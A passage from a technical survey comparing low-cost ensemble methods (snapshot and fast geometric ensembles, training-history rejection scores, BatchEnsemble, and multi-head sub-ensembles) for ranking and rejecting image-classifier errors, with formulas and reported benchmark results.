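3. Raise the learning rate back to $\alpha_0$ at once, which pushes the weights out of that region, and go on training from there.
4. Repeat for $M$ cycles, which together take as long as training one ordinary network.
5. For a new input, average the class probabilities from the last $m$ copies. These have trained longest and usually make the fewest errors.

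Within each cycle the learning rate follows half a cosine wave. At training step $t$ of $T$ it is

$$\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right)$$

where mod gives the number of steps since the cycle began. For one set of networks, Huang and colleagues divided 300 epochs (passes through the training data) into six cycles of 50. With $\alpha_0=0.2$, the rate is 0.181 after 10 epochs, 0.131 after 20, 0.069 after 30, 0.019 after 40 and almost zero after 50. The system then saves a copy and jumps back to 0.2. By epoch 300 it has six copies for the price of one training run. But it has to store all the copies it uses and run each of them on every input, so six copies cost as much in storage and prediction as six separately trained networks.

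The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100 for two sizes of DenseNet, a convolutional design, after equal amounts of training.

| Method | DenseNet-40 | DenseNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 24.42% | 19.25% |
| Six copies from an ordinary run | 24.63% | 19.30% |
| Six short runs, each from new random weights | 22.51% | 18.38% |
| Snapshot ensemble ($\alpha_0=0.2$) | 21.93% | 17.41% |

Copies saved during an ordinary run without restarts brought no benefit, so the restarts are essential. The third row shows a deep ensemble whose members each trained for 50 epochs, which was too few for the larger network. With a larger budget, the deep ensemble catches up with the snapshot ensemble, and Huang and colleagues expect it to eventually do better.

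The number of cycles involves the same compromise. With DenseNet-40, the error rate was 22.92% for two cycles, 21.89% for eight and 22.16% for ten. On ImageNet, with a total of 90 epochs, two cycles lowered the error rate from 24.01% to 23.33%, but three cycles lowered it only to 23.96%. Huang and colleagues describe the DenseNet-40 snapshot ensemble as comparable to two separate, fully trained networks. They measured only accuracy, so these results don't show how well the averaged copies rank errors.

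### Short cycles around a trained network

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found reason to expect that useful copies of a network could lie much closer together. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts and looked for paths between their weights. Along a straight line the error rate rose steeply, to 90% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but they also found a path with a single bend along which loss and error stayed almost constant. A network partway along such a path made usefully different predictions from the network at the end.

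Their method, fast geometric ensembling, trains one network normally for about 80% of the budget and then takes small steps away from it, staying in the region of low error without computing these paths. For ResNet-164, the learning rate falls linearly from 0.05 to 0.0005 and rises again over four epochs, and the system saves a copy of the network at each low point. Snapshot cycles take 20 to 40 epochs and move the weights about six times as far between copies.

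Garipov and colleagues compared the two methods with separately trained ResNet-164 networks, giving each the same training budget of either 150 or 450 epochs. The table shows error rates.

| Dataset | Epochs | Separate networks | Snapshot ensemble | Fast geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 150 | 21.5% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 450 | 18.59% | 18.91% | 18.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 4.72% | 4.66% | 4.54% |
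| CIFAR-10 | 450 | 3.77% | 4.30% | 3.98% |

A budget of 150 epochs is only enough to train one network the usual way, and snapshot ensembling and fast geometric ensembling both beat that network. With 450 epochs, three separately trained networks beat the snapshot ensemble on both datasets, even though the snapshot ensemble averaged 12 copies (four from each of three runs) and so needed four times as much arithmetic per prediction. Fast geometric ensembling beat both on CIFAR-100, but it averaged about 18 copies.

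Fast geometric ensembling can also improve a network that is already trained. Training a pretrained ResNet-50 for five more epochs and ensembling four sets of weights lowered the ImageNet error rate from 23.87% to 23.31%.

### Why copies from one run agree too often

Every copy after the first inherits what the previous copy learned, including its mistakes, because a restart changes the weights a good deal but does not erase them. Two fast geometric copies of ResNet-164 gave different answers on 14.57% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for two separately trained networks. Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary checkpoints. Snapshot copies move further apart than fast geometric ones. When Huang and colleagues blended the weights of the last copy with those of earlier copies, the blended networks usually had higher error, which suggests that most copies had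 settled in different regions.

The effect on the average is easy to estimate. Suppose the copies' probabilities for the true class all have variance $\sigma^2$ over training runs, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

which equals the variance for $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$ independent networks. If $\rho$ is 0.5, five copies are worth 1.7 independent networks, and no number of copies is worth more than two.

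With snapshots, a doubtful answer keeps its high confidence, so the system may fail to reject it. Suppose a network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99. Four separately trained networks might give that class 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.45. The average over all five is 0.79, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the answer. Four other snapshots from the first network's training run might instead give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.94. The average is then 0.97, and the system accepts the wrong answer.

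### How many separate networks a cheap method is worth

Ashukha and colleagues proposed a common scale for such methods, the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE). It is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that performs at least as well as $k$ copies from method $m$:

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\geq 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{deep}}(l)\geq \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

The calibrated log-likelihood (CLL) is the average log-probability that a system gives to the true class after temperature scaling with the best temperature. On ImageNet, the negative CLL (lower is better) was 0.935 for one ResNet-50 and 0.823 for five separate ones. Five snapshot copies reached 0.865, which corresponds to 2.2 separate networks by interpolation between whole ensemble sizes.

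| Network and dataset | Snapshot: 5 copies | 10 | 50 | Fast geometric: 5 copies | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

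The scale starts at 1, so it doesn't show when an ensemble does worse than a single network. Five snapshot copies of ResNet-110 did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, with a negative CLL of 0.153 against 0.150. Fast geometric ensembling gains little from more copies in most rows, because it stays near one solution. Snapshot ensembles also levelled off on ImageNet, where 10, 25 and 50 copies had measured equivalents of 3.2, 4.0 and 4.2. With a correlation of 0.22, the simple formula above gives similar values of 3.4, 4.0 and 4.2. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that their learning-rate settings were part of the cause.

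These snapshot ensembles also took longer to train as they grew, since each copy needed a full cycle of 40 or 45 epochs. Ten copies of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 took 400 epochs, as long as one ordinary network in the study. They were equivalent to 4.7 separately trained networks, which would have taken 1,880 epochs. On the CIFAR datasets, methods that save copies along a run typically needed one-half to one-fifth as many epochs as a deep ensemble of equal quality, but predictions could take up to 25 times as much computation. Fifty copies on ImageNet took 2,250 epochs, enough to train 25 separate networks at the 90 epochs Huang and colleagues allowed for one.

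Averaging one network's predictions over altered copies of an image is an alternative to snapshot ensembles that needs no extra training. Ashukha and colleagues ran one ResNet-50 on 50 randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each ImageNet photograph and averaged the predictions. The negative CLL was 0.805, equal to that of ten separately trained networks on the unaltered images and better than the 0.830 of an ensemble of 50 snapshots. The method helped less on the much smaller CIFAR images.

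The DEE is based on likelihood, which rises with better accuracy and calibration as well as with better ranking. In the study, the correlation between CLL and accuracy was above 0.95. Two systems with the same DEE could therefore have quite different AURCs, and five snapshots that are equivalent to 2.2 networks by DEE may be equivalent to more or fewer for rejection. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, also found that snapshot ensembles performed worse than deep ensembles on images of industrial parts.

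### Rejecting by the history of an answer

Checkpoints from a training run can also supply a rejection score without changing the final network's predictions. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) keep the final network's prediction and check how often earlier checkpoints predicted a different class. The method needs saved checkpoints but no special learning rate schedule.

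Let $a_t$ be 1 if checkpoint $t$ gives the input a different label from the final network and 0 if it gives the same one. Among training examples, let $e_t$ be the mean of $a_t$ and $v_t$ its variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, the share of training examples with a given value of $a_t$ is at most

$$\frac{v_t}{(a_t-e_t)^2}$$

In the experiments, $e_t$ was close to zero for most of training, so for a checkpoint that disagrees the bound is roughly $v_t$. This variance shrinks as training proceeds. An input whose label is still changing late in training therefore behaves unlike the examples the network has learned, and Rabanser and colleagues suppose that its final label is more likely to be wrong. They approximate $v_t$ by $1-t^k$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1 over the course of training, and average it over the checkpoints that disagree:

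$$s_{\text{avg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_t v_t a_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

The system accepts the input if $s_{\text{avg}}$ is above a threshold, or if no checkpoint disagreed. The best setting was $k=0.05$. Rabanser's later thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, replaces the average with a sum over $T$ checkpoints, for which low values are safe:

$$g(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k a_t$$

The table applies both formulas to four imaginary inputs and ten checkpoints, with $k=0.05$ for the average and $k=1$ for the sum.

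| Checkpoints that disagree with the final label | Average (high is safe) | Sum (low is safe) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.081 | 0.6 |
| 1, 8, 9 | 0.042 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.8 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.047 | 3.6 |

The first input is the safest under both formulas. But under the average, an input whose label differed at all of the first eight checkpoints looks safer than one whose label differed only at the eighth, because the early disagreements raise the average. The sum doesn't have this problem, since every disagreement adds to it.

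Rabanser and colleagues tested the average with VGG-16 networks. The table shows the coverage each method reached at a given selective risk.

| Dataset | Selective risk | Label history | Single-model confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 86.4% | 79.1% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 75.9% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| SVHN | 1% | 96.3% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 95.7% |
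| SVHN | 0.5% | 88.1% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 87.9% |
| Cats & Dogs | 1% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 88.6% | 93.6% |
| Cats & Dogs | 0.5% | 85.7% | 68.4% | 70.1% | 86.0% |

Label history and single-model confidence had the same error rate at full coverage on each dataset (6.07% on CIFAR-10, for example), so label history's gain comes from better ranking. This is stronger evidence about error detection than the accuracy and likelihood tests of snapshot ensembles provide. Self-adaptive training did about equally well and runs only one network per prediction, but it requires changing how the network is trained, while label history also works for a network that is already in use.

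This result is compatible with the poor results of mutual information in earlier tests, even though label history also measures disagreement. Mutual information misses inputs that are equally ambiguous for every network. The preferred label of such an input can still flip with each small change in the weights, and label history records these flips. The thesis similarly argues that instability during training reflects both noise in the data and what the model has not learned.

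### Combining label history with a deep ensemble

The thesis compares the label-history score with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars and Food101, using ResNet-18. The score beat both single-model confidence and self-adaptive training, and did about as well as a deep ensemble. Calculating the score for each member of a deep ensemble and averaging the results worked best. The thesis attributes this to the checkpoints' variation around each solution, which adds to the differences between separate runs.

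Label history makes prediction slower. Rabanser and colleagues needed 25 to 50 checkpoints for very competitive results, and hundreds gave better coverage at the lowest error rates. A system with 25 checkpoints runs five times as many networks per input as an ordinary ensemble of five, and one that combines five members with 25 checkpoints each runs 125. Label history therefore suits users who lack the resources to train again but can tolerate slow predictions, such as a laboratory that analyses its scans overnight.

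Rabanser and colleagues note that the score can also fail in both directions, since a network may be right about an input whose predicted label never settled, and a predicted label may settle on the wrong class. If every saved checkpoint predicts the same wrong class, the input gets the safest possible score, and the system accepts the error at any threshold. The thesis adds that very large networks and aggressive learning-rate schedules can make the checkpoints almost identical, leaving little disagreement to measure. It suggests saving more checkpoints, retraining with the data in a different order, or adding a few ensemble members.

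## Batch ensembles: members that share one weight matrix

Snapshot ensembles and label histories reduce training, but the system still has to store every copy. Batch ensembles reduce storage instead, because their members share one large set of weights and each adds only a few numbers of its own. Researchers disagree about whether the members differ enough to act as an ensemble. In the one benchmark below that measures selective prediction directly, a batch ensemble did no better than a single network on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet.

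### How one matrix serves several members

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. In a deep ensemble every member has its own matrix. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all members the same matrix $W$ and gave each member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ with one entry per input of the layer and $s_i$ with one entry per output. The member's weight from input $k$ to output $j$ is

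$$W^{(i)}_{kj}=W_{kj}\,r_{ik}\,s_{ij}$$

The products $r_{ik}s_{ij}$ make up the outer product of the two vectors, a matrix the same size as $W$. Multiplying $W$ by this matrix entry by entry gives the member's weights. Training adjusts the shared $W$ and all the vectors together. In convolutional layers, the vectors scale whole input and output channels.

No member ever needs to build its own matrix. If the layer receives inputs $x_k$, output $j$ of member $i$ is

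$$\sum_k W_{kj}\,r_{ik}\,s_{ij}\,x_k = s_{ij}\sum_k W_{kj}\,(r_{ik}x_k)$$

so the member can scale its inputs by $r_i$, multiply them by the shared matrix, and scale the results by $s_i$. Suppose the shared weights are 1 and 2 from the first input and 3 and 4 from the second, with $r=(1,-1)$ and $s=(1,0.5)$. The member's own weights are then 1 and 1 from the first input and −3 and −2 from the second. For the input (1, 2) they give −5 and −3. The shortcut scales the input to (1, −2), gets −5 and −6 from the shared matrix, and scales these to −5 and −3.

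All the members can therefore run in one pass. The system copies each input once per member and stacks the copies as the rows of a matrix $X$. It puts the matching vectors in the rows of $R$ and $S$ and computes

$$Y=\phi\big(((X\circ R)\,W)\circ S\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $\phi$ is the layer's activation function. Three inputs and four members make twelve rows, and a single multiplication by $W$ handles all twelve.

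### Less storage, but not less arithmetic

The table compares the storage for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs.

| System | Weights stored | Relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 262,144 | 1 |
| Four separate networks | 1,048,576 | 4 |
| Batch ensemble of four | 266,240 | 1.016 |

Each additional member adds 1,024 weights to the layer instead of 262,144. The vectors make up a larger share of the weights in narrow layers, and Wen and colleagues report about 10% more parameters for a batch ensemble of four ResNet-32 networks.

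Batch ensembles don't reduce the arithmetic, because every member still multiplies its own scaled inputs by the whole matrix. Four members need 4 × 262,144 = 1,048,576 MACs per input in this layer, as many as four separate networks, plus 4,096 multiplications for the scaling. The batch ensemble can still save time, because a graphics processor with spare capacity works through twelve rows almost as fast as three and has to load the weights only once. Wen and colleagues measured predictions about three times as fast as those of four separate networks. A server that already fills its processors with large batches would gain much less.

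The amount of computation needed for training depends on how the members receive the data. Wen and colleagues split each batch of 128 images among four members, so each saw 32. Because each member learned from only a quarter of the images in each pass, they trained for 375 epochs instead of 250 to compensate. Repeating every image for every member avoids this problem but requires most of the computation of training the members separately.

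### The original results

Wen and colleagues tested four-member ensembles on the CIFAR datasets, using a ResNet-32 with four times the usual number of filters. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, both in percent.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.31 | 78.32 | 3.27 | 9.28 |
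| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.72 | 78.89 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Batch ensemble | 95.94 | 80.32 | 2.37 | 8.89 |
| Four separate networks | 96.30 | 81.02 | 2.32 | 6.82 |

The batch ensemble achieved 64% of the separate networks' accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. It also beat four separate, shallower networks, which reached 95.59% and 79.09% with slightly more storage. Some of its lead over the single network may come from longer training, since dropout also improved when trained for 375 epochs.

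On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the batch ensemble members disagreed with each other less than separately trained networks do. With half the data or less, they disagreed about as much as separately trained networks, and the accuracies changed in the same way.

| Share of training images | One network | Batch ensemble | Four separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.22% | 95.61% | 96.09% |
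| 50% | 92.20% | 92.93% | 93.01% |
| 20% | 82.32% | 86.08% | 86.17% |
| 10% | 69.37% | 76.75% | 76.77% |

Sharing weights removed more than half of the ensemble's gain when the members were trained on all the data, but almost none of it when they were trained on a tenth. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the starting values. They filled $r_i$ and $s_i$ with random signs, +1 or −1, so the members began with very different weights even though they shared $W$. A network trained on little data stays close to its starting weights, so the members remain different. With more data, training changes the weights further, and the limited freedom of the two vectors has more effect.

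These experiments established that batch ensembles can be more accurate than one network. They did not measure how well averaged confidence ranks errors.

### Members that barely differ

The main challenge came six years later, in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* by Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs and compared four members of each kind, averaging over five random seeds. They measured disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in their formula equals mutual information.

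| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Cross-entropy | Divergence between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 0.237 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.210 | 0.022 |
| Batch ensemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.230 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.152 | 0.037 |

The batch ensemble is close to the single network in every column. Even dropout produced about ten times as much disagreement as the batch ensemble. The batch ensemble's members also disagreed far less than the deep ensemble's on heavily corrupted images (a divergence of 0.008 versus 0.176) and on unfamiliar SVHN house numbers (0.010 versus 0.277). The batch ensemble's confidence was no better than a single network's for identifying the house numbers as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.888 versus 0.893, while the deep ensemble reached 0.924.

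Zamyatin and colleagues did not measure error ranking, but such low disagreement leaves little room for averaging to improve it. A divergence of 0.002 nats per image adds up to 20 nats over 10,000 test images. In the earlier example, where three members give a class 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.63, the divergence is 0.118 nats. Twenty nats would be enough for only about 170 such images, while the batch ensemble made about 620 errors. If all the divergence were in those 170 images, the averaged confidence on the others would be almost the same as any one member's, and so would their ranking. The deep ensemble's total would be enough for about 3,100 such images.

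The batch ensemble also saved little training time. Zamyatin and colleagues repeated every image for every member, and training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network. The only large saving was in storage, with 11.22 million parameters compared with the deep ensemble's 44.71 million.

They also tried to give the members more freedom by adjusting the weights inside each convolution filter instead of scaling whole channels. The divergence on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.010, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. This version also loses most of the storage advantage. For a three-by-three filter, four members need 33 numbers (nine shared weights plus six for each member), compared with 36 for four separate filters.

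### What the shared matrix rules out

Zamyatin and colleagues suggest a mathematical reason for the similarity. If two members have weight matrices $A$ and $B$ with no zero entries, dividing $A$ by $B$ entry by entry cancels the shared matrix and leaves an outer product of two vectors. In any two-by-two block of an outer product, the two diagonals have equal products. The ratios between two members' weights therefore can't be 2 and 1 in one row and 1 and 2 in the next, because 2 × 2 is not 1 × 1. Separately trained networks don't have this restriction. The weight combinations that a batch ensemble can reach have measure zero among all those that separately trained networks could have, so a random draw from a continuous distribution would almost surely miss them.

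This is correct but shows little about how alike the members must be, since two networks that share a single weight and are otherwise independent also occupy a set of measure zero. The number of free parameters is more informative. In the 512 by 512 layer, four separate members have about four times as many as a batch ensemble. But this number doesn't determine how different the predictions can be, because changing the signs in $r_i$ and $s_i$ is enough to turn one random network into a very different one.

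The stronger evidence comes from trained networks. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a batch ensemble and a deep ensemble on the MNIST digits, each with four small fully connected members. The batch ensemble's members chose the same class for almost every image, whether it was an ordinary digit, a corrupted digit or a photograph of clothing. Their weights also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The deep ensemble's members had dissimilar weights and often disagreed. So on this simple task, the batch ensemble's four members had learned practically the same function.

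### A favourable test on industrial parts

Thuy and Benoit reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a small network with 80,865 parameters to recognize five parts from a truck factory, such as a hammer and a hook, in computer-generated images. They used 5,100 images for training and 1,500 for testing. Their deep, batch and snapshot ensembles had eight members. They also tested a three-member MIMO ensemble, which trains several subnetworks inside one network. The table shows resource use relative to one network.

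| Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Training time | Prediction time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 97.72% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.53% | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Batch ensemble | 98.65% | 0.050 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 97.15% | 0.105 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| MIMO ensemble | 96.63% | 0.106 | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

The batch ensemble made about 20 errors on the test images, the deep ensemble 22 and the single network 34. The difference between the two ensembles is too small to be meaningful, but both clearly did better than the other methods. The prediction time is short partly because the network is so small that it leaves most of a graphics processor idle.

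Thuy and Benoit also wanted to know whether the members disagreed in the right places. They collected 3,000 images of ten other parts, which the networks had never seen, and counted how often each member chose a different class from the ensemble's average. If $d_{\text{in}}$ is the share of familiar images on which this happens and $d_{\text{out}}$ the share of unfamiliar ones, their Diversity Quality score is the harmonic mean

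$$DQ_1=\frac{2\,(1-d_{\text{in}})\,d_{\text{out}}}{(1-d_{\text{in}})+d_{\text{out}}}$$

A member that disagrees on 1% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones scores 0.57. If it disagrees on 0.1% of familiar images and 5% of unfamiliar ones, it scores only 0.10, because a harmonic mean is low when either of its components is low. The deep and batch ensembles scored highest. The snapshot ensemble scored lowest because most of its copies rarely disagreed on the unfamiliar parts.

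This score rewards the detection of unfamiliar inputs and can work against error detection. Suppose the ensemble misclassifies 30 of the 1,500 familiar images. A member that disagrees on exactly those 30 is very useful for detecting errors, while one that disagrees on 30 correctly classified images only lowers confidence in right answers. Both have a $d_{\text{in}}$ of 2%, and both would score better if they never disagreed on familiar images.

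The study's rejection test has the same two weaknesses as the first threshold test of deep ensembles. Thuy and Benoit mixed familiar and unfamiliar images and discarded predictions whose entropy exceeded a threshold. Two thirds of the images showed unfamiliar parts, on which every answer was wrong. At low thresholds, about 65% of the deep ensemble's accepted answers were correct, compared with 45% for the single network. The batch ensemble did better than both at every threshold, but it tended to give unfamiliar parts slightly higher entropy than the deep ensemble did, so it may simply have answered fewer of them at a fixed threshold. The result is good evidence that the members differed on unfamiliar parts, but only weak evidence that the batch ensemble ranks errors on familiar parts as well as a deep ensemble does.

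### The batch ensemble in a selective prediction benchmark

The probly benchmark of Hofman and colleagues fills part of this gap by measuring selective prediction on familiar images. Its batch ensemble and deep ensemble each have ten members. The table gives AURC with the entropy of the members' average prediction as the rejection score. The single-network values come from rounded areas under the accuracy-rejection curve.

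| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One network | about 0.007 | about 0.073 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.0074 | 0.0879 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0030 | 0.0655 |

On CIFAR-10, a batch ensemble of ten members did no better than a single network. On ImageNet, its AURC was about 20% higher than the single network's. The choice of score made little difference there, since averaged confidence gave an AURC of 0.0887 and the Brier version of total uncertainty gave 0.0883. The higher AURC could come from more errors, a worse ranking of the predictions, or both.

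The way Hofman and colleagues built the batch ensemble may explain some of the damage. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and multiplied its weights by random factors close to 1. Each change is small, but the changes compound across ResNet-50's layers, of which there are about 50, and further training had to correct the combined effect. The deep ensemble's members started from the same kind of pretrained network with its weights unchanged.

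Hofman and colleagues also found signs that a batch ensemble's members rarely disagree. They tried to recognize unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals using a disagreement score that is zero whenever all members prefer the same class. Switching from mutual information to this score lowered the deep ensemble's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.753. The batch ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.771 to 0.536, close to chance, because its score was zero on most images. This agrees with what Zamyatin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

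### What could reconcile the findings

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and the original ones largely to scale, because Wen and colleagues trained wider and deeper networks for several times as many epochs. They suspect that much of the original gain came from the extra capacity. But capacity alone cannot explain that gain, because the single network in the original comparison had the same width and depth. The original network, a ResNet-32 with four times the usual filters, also had fewer weights (roughly 7.5 million) than Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet-18 (11.17 million). The industrial study got good results from a network with about one hundredth as many weights as either. Longer training remains a possible cause of the gap.

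The starting values of the vectors divide the studies more neatly. Wen and colleagues and Thuy and Benoit used random signs. Zamyatin and colleagues and Hofman and colleagues drew the entries from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large layer, two members that start this way have weights with a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

whereas random signs give a similarity of about zero.

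| Test | Training images | Starting values | Similarity at the start | Batch ensemble compared with one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Random signs | 0 | 0.6 points more accurate |
| Thuy and Benoit, industrial parts | 5,100 | Random signs | 0 | 0.9 points more accurate |
| Zamyatin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Normal, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.64 | 0.3 points less accurate |
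| Hofman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | Normal, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.64 | About the same AURC |
| Hofman and colleagues, ImageNet | 1.28 million | Normal, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.98 | AURC about 20% higher |

Negative entries plausibly help members differ because hidden units in these networks typically pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's sum by a positive number changes the strength of its response but not which inputs it responds to. Multiplying by −1 makes it respond to inputs for which it previously output zero, so two members can begin to build different features from the same shared weights. With $\sigma=0.5$, only about 2% of the entries are negative, and with $\sigma=0.1$ practically none are. However, starting values may not be the full explanation. The MNIST members ended up with a similarity close to 1, well above 0.64, so training seems to have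 pulled them closer together.

The industrial study also had about as many training images as a tenth of CIFAR-10, and with that much data Wen and colleagues found almost no difference between shared and separate weights. A batch ensemble may therefore suit a factory with a few thousand labelled images better than a service that trains on millions.

None of the four papers varies the starting values while holding everything else fixed, and none reports an AURC for a batch ensemble that started from random signs. That experiment would need only one network design, one dataset and two ways to set the vectors' starting values. Until someone runs it, a user can measure the divergence between members on held-out images. If the divergence is close to zero, averaging can hardly change the order of the predictions, and a single network would rank them about as well with much less computation.

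## Multi-head ensembles, subnetworks and distillation

A multi-head ensemble has one body, which computes features of the input, and several heads that each turn those features into class probabilities. The body runs only once per input, whereas batch ensembles share weights but still repeat the arithmetic for every member. However, the heads can only disagree about information that the body passes on. Other methods put separate members inside one network, or train one network to imitate a finished ensemble. Few tests have measured how well any of these methods ranks errors, and the two ImageNet results below are unfavourable.

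### Where to split the network

Lee and colleagues studied how many layers ensemble members can share. Their TreeNets have shared early layers that split into separate branches, and the system averages the branches' probabilities. All branches train together, so the shared layers learn from every branch's errors.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for five branches of an AlexNet-type network. The arithmetic follows from AlexNet's standard layer sizes.

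| Layers shared | Arithmetic repeated in each branch | Total, relative to one network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five separate networks) | 100% | 5.0 | 59.47% |
| First convolution | 85% | 4.4 | 59.62% |
| First two convolutions | 55% | 3.2 | 59.32% |
| First three convolutions | 34% | 2.4 | 58.39% |
| First four convolutions | 18% | 1.7 | 57.73% |
| All five convolutions | 8% | 1.3 | 55.25% |
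| One network | – | 1.0 | 56.79% |

Sharing two convolutional layers saves over a third of the arithmetic with almost no loss of accuracy. Sharing more layers saves more arithmetic but lowers accuracy, and when all five were shared, the five branches did worse than a single network. Sharing convolutional layers saves little storage, because 96% of AlexNet's weights are in the three layers after them.

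With another design, Network in Network, four branches reached 65.5% to 65.7% accuracy at every split point Lee and colleagues tried, compared with 64.1% for four separate networks. Each branch was also 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on its own than an independent network. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning from several branches improves the early layers. Better early layers would raise accuracy without making the members more varied, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that a TreeNet ranks errors as well as separate networks do.

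Splitting at the last layer adds the least computation and storage. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, that layer accounts for about 0.05% of the arithmetic and 8% of the weights. Ten heads therefore add less than 0.5% to the arithmetic and increase storage to about 1.7 times that of one network.

### New heads on a finished body

Sub-ensembles also require less training. In *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, Valdenegro-Toro (2019) trained one complete network, froze its body, and trained additional randomly initialized heads on that body. Each head used the full training set.

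On SVHN house numbers, sub-ensembles with the smallest heads took as little as one-fifteenth of a deep ensemble's computation to run, but they barely improved likelihood. Larger heads, which duplicated more of the network, came close to the deep ensemble's likelihood with a fifth to half of its computation. The sub-ensembles had a higher error rate than the deep ensemble in every case.

The quality of the shared body also limits how well a sub-ensemble performs. When Valdenegro-Toro repeated the procedure ten times, the sub-ensemble's error rate closely followed that of the original network. A poor training run of that network affects the features that all the heads use, whereas in a deep ensemble a poor run affects only one member.

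### Why the heads agree

Let $b(x)$ be the features that the body computes for input $x$, and let head $m$ give the probabilities $p_m(x)=h_m(b(x))$. If two inputs have the same features, each head gives them the same probabilities, so the average over any number of heads is also the same for both. For example, a body trained on ultrasound scans may respond to a nodule's size and brightness but not to its faintly irregular edge. No head can then use the edge to lower its confidence in a benign diagnosis. A separately trained network might have learned to detect such edges, and its lower confidence would reduce the ensemble's average confidence in that diagnosis.

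Linear heads also tend to agree about the information that the features do contain. Training a linear head on fixed features with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, there is only one minimum. Heads trained on the same data therefore move towards the same weights, and random initialization, the main source of diversity in a deep ensemble, has little effect.

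Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, found the same behaviour in heads trained together with their body. The heads gave nearly identical predictions on all test images. TreeNets varied more, but their branches' predictions were still clearly correlated. *Multi-Loss Sub-Ensembles for Accurate Classification with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) proposes giving each head a different loss function. This can make the heads differ, but it doesn't give them information that the body omits.

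Hofman and colleagues tested a sub-ensemble of ten linear heads on selective prediction in their probly benchmark. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Sub-ensemble, ten heads | 0.902 | 0.994 |
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 0.935 | 0.997 |

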